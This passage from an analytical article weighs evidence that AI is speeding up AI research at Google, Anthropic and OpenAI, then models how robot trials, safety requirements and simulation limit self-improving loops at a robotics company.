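20 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ hours

| Job | With a library of fixes | With an agent that improves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| 2 | 11 hours | 16 hours |
| 3 | 6.5 hours | 12.8 hours |
| 5 | 3.1 hours | 8.2 hours |
| 10 | 2.04 hours | 2.7 hours |
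| 12 | 2.01 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 20 | 2 hours | 17 minutes |

The library cuts the time by 45% from the first job to the second, but by less than 1% from the tenth to the eleventh, because almost nothing familiar is left to speed up. The improving agent keeps cutting the time by 20% with each job, because it also gets faster at the new parts. If that continued forever, any number of jobs would fit into 100 hours. In practice, a limit such as the time a robot takes to move would stop it.

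The library is ahead from the second job to the eleventh, so large early savings can't show whether the gains are compounding. Koetsier reports a drop between a robot's first task and its later ones, which a library could explain. To show compounding, General Robotics would need to publish times for a long series of unfamiliar jobs of similar difficulty, all done with the same language model. Otherwise, a better model from OpenAI could account for the whole improvement.

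GRID has only about a dozen customers, so its library is probably still at the stage where it improves quickly, with each new robot bringing faults that the next customer will also encounter. The company can therefore expect large gains for some time without any recursive self-improvement.

Even a loop that improves the agent can level off, because the easy improvements come first. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, writes that each new efficiency gain in AI research takes more work to find than the one before. Human researchers used to offset this by hiring more people and buying more computing power. If AI speeds up progress, it also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so its contribution must keep growing just to maintain the faster pace.

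### Evidence from AI companies

Companies that build their own language models are the most likely to have the full loop of AI improving itself. The evidence from three of them is mixed.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, and that the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement (about 75%) rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. Yet about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

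In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in just over five weeks. Kavukcuoglu had also said on the lab's podcast that AI agents already control some of the computing power for developing the next Gemini and use it to run experiments. But according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), Kavukcuoglu acknowledged that a complete self-improvement cycle without people is still far off, and Google did not disclose how much of the recent improvement came from automated research.

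The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. AI could be a major cause of progress without making it faster, if research would otherwise have slowed as ideas became harder to find. Frequent releases don't prove faster progress either, since a company can release several versions of one generation close together. The head of a lab facing fierce competition also has some reason to sound optimistic. The October report is better evidence about speed because it covers the whole research process.

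Anthropic's case for acceleration is stronger, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from continuing. The public models alone could suggest a single jump, but including unreleased models makes the case for a lasting acceleration clearer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

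If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra reasons as follows:

1. A model's capability depends on both computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of experiments stays the same, the amount of work has to rise by the square of that number, or roughly four to nine times.
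3. After several months at the faster pace, the easy ideas have gone, so the figure is now perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about 12 times, which is close. But METR's early trials with programmers showed that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

Google and Anthropic both reported that AI wrote at least three-quarters of their code. Google found no significant acceleration, while METR found a doubling at Anthropic. An 80% share at General Robotics is therefore compatible with either result.

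OpenAI's data show a sharp change, but not its cause. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. METR analysed the results for 13 models, which OpenAI had tested on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text rose on average by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it.

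AI doing research could explain this jump, but so could human work that finally paid off. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. OpenAI may simply have fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated ideas, and used computing power it already had. A jump of this kind would not repeat every year.

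Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 in OpenAI's record, despite nearly three years of obvious progress. The test code set was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact.

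Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news article, reports that METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use a long series of output tokens. A model could get much better at predicting the next piece of text without gaining as much from long reasoning.

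*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a more sceptical argument by comparing forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. One projection implied that by September, the best models could do tasks that take a person 26.7 hours, with 80% success. Naam says that is 133 times the figure for real work at OpenAI and 177 times the figure at Google, which implies tasks of about 12 and nine minutes respectively. Anthropic may be further ahead, and some of the tasks staff tried may have been impossible. Still, benchmarks favour tidy tasks that software can score, and setting up a robot in a customer's factory is much messier.

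### What does physical work add?

AI research needs computers for its experiments, and robot research also needs robots, which have to move in real time. An agent can write a pouring skill in seconds, but the liquid doesn't pour any faster when a robot tests it.

Suppose each round of improving a skill takes ten hours of agents' work and ten hours of trials on one robot. If the agents become twice as fast every round, the rounds take 20, 15, 12.5 and then 11.25 hours. Even if the agents' speed keeps doubling, the whole loop will never become twice as fast as it was at the start, because every round still includes ten hours of trials.

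Resetting the bench adds to those ten hours, but agents can automate some of it, as they did in Nvidia's ENPIRE project. A robot that resets its own bench can work all 168 hours a week instead of the 40 when staff are present, so it can run 4.2 times as many trials. It also wears out sooner. A robot designed for 16,000 hours of operation would reach that in about 22 months and would need new gripper pads long before then. Worn parts also affect the results, since a trial may fail because of the pads rather than the new policy.

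Safety requirements slow the loop further. A simulated arm can break equipment repeatedly while it learns, but a real one has to move slowly around people and must avoid some actions entirely. When a revised skill creates a new hazard, a person has to assess the hazard before the robot can use the skill.

Eight robots working in parallel would cut the ten hours to an hour and a quarter, if the trials divide evenly. But that gain happens only once. To keep halving the time, the company would have to double its fleet every round, and after ten doublings it would need 8,192 robots. Training with DreamControl, the method that General Robotics helped develop, used that many simulated environments at once on one graphics processor.

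This makes simulation the most promising way round the physical limits, but only for tasks it represents well.

Cotra's model of AI research can be adapted to robots. If agents multiply the amount of engineering work by *L*, and fleets and simulation multiply the number of useful experiments by *E*, progress speeds up by a factor of

Lᵃ × E¹⁻ᵃ

where *a* is the relative importance of engineering work, between 0 and 1. The table shows what happens when agents make ten times as much engineering work possible. The values of *a* are illustrative.

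| Situation | *a* | *E* | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work and experiments matter equally, no extra experiments | 0.5 | 1 | 3.2 times |
| Experiments matter more, no extra experiments | 0.25 | 1 | 1.8 times |
| Experiments matter more, and there are ten times as many | 0.25 | 10 | 10 times |

### Will robotics speed up soon?

The case for a rapid acceleration rests on the last row. Agents can build simulations and run them day and night, and growing fleets of robots provide more real trials. A fix found on one robot can be copied to thousands, whereas each human apprentice has to learn it separately. Robotics also benefits from general AI research without paying for it. New general-purpose language models largely explain the recent jump in Playground's index of robot-control systems. If the doubling that METR found at Anthropic continues, robots will benefit too, even if no robotics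 company improves a language model.

The opposing argument is that robotics can't easily multiply useful experiments. Factories have to build the robots, technicians have to install them, and each site has its own lighting, parts and rules. Contact between objects remains hard to simulate, so the most valuable trials are often the slow ones on real robots. Hans Peter Brondmo, who used to run Google's former robotics project Everyday Robots, makes a similar point in the press release, saying that robotics will have no "ChatGPT moment" and will advance "deployment-by-deployment". He offers this as praise for GRID, but the process he describes is much slower than recursive self-improvement.

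Progress in robotics will probably speed up soon, but unevenly. Finding objects, navigating and picking up sturdy items should improve fastest, because simulation and general AI models already help most with those tasks. Tasks that depend on delicate contact, such as fitting connectors or pouring liquids, will improve only with better simulators or many more hours on real robots. General Robotics can benefit from both, but the number of useful trials its agents can run will limit how much its own loop speeds up.
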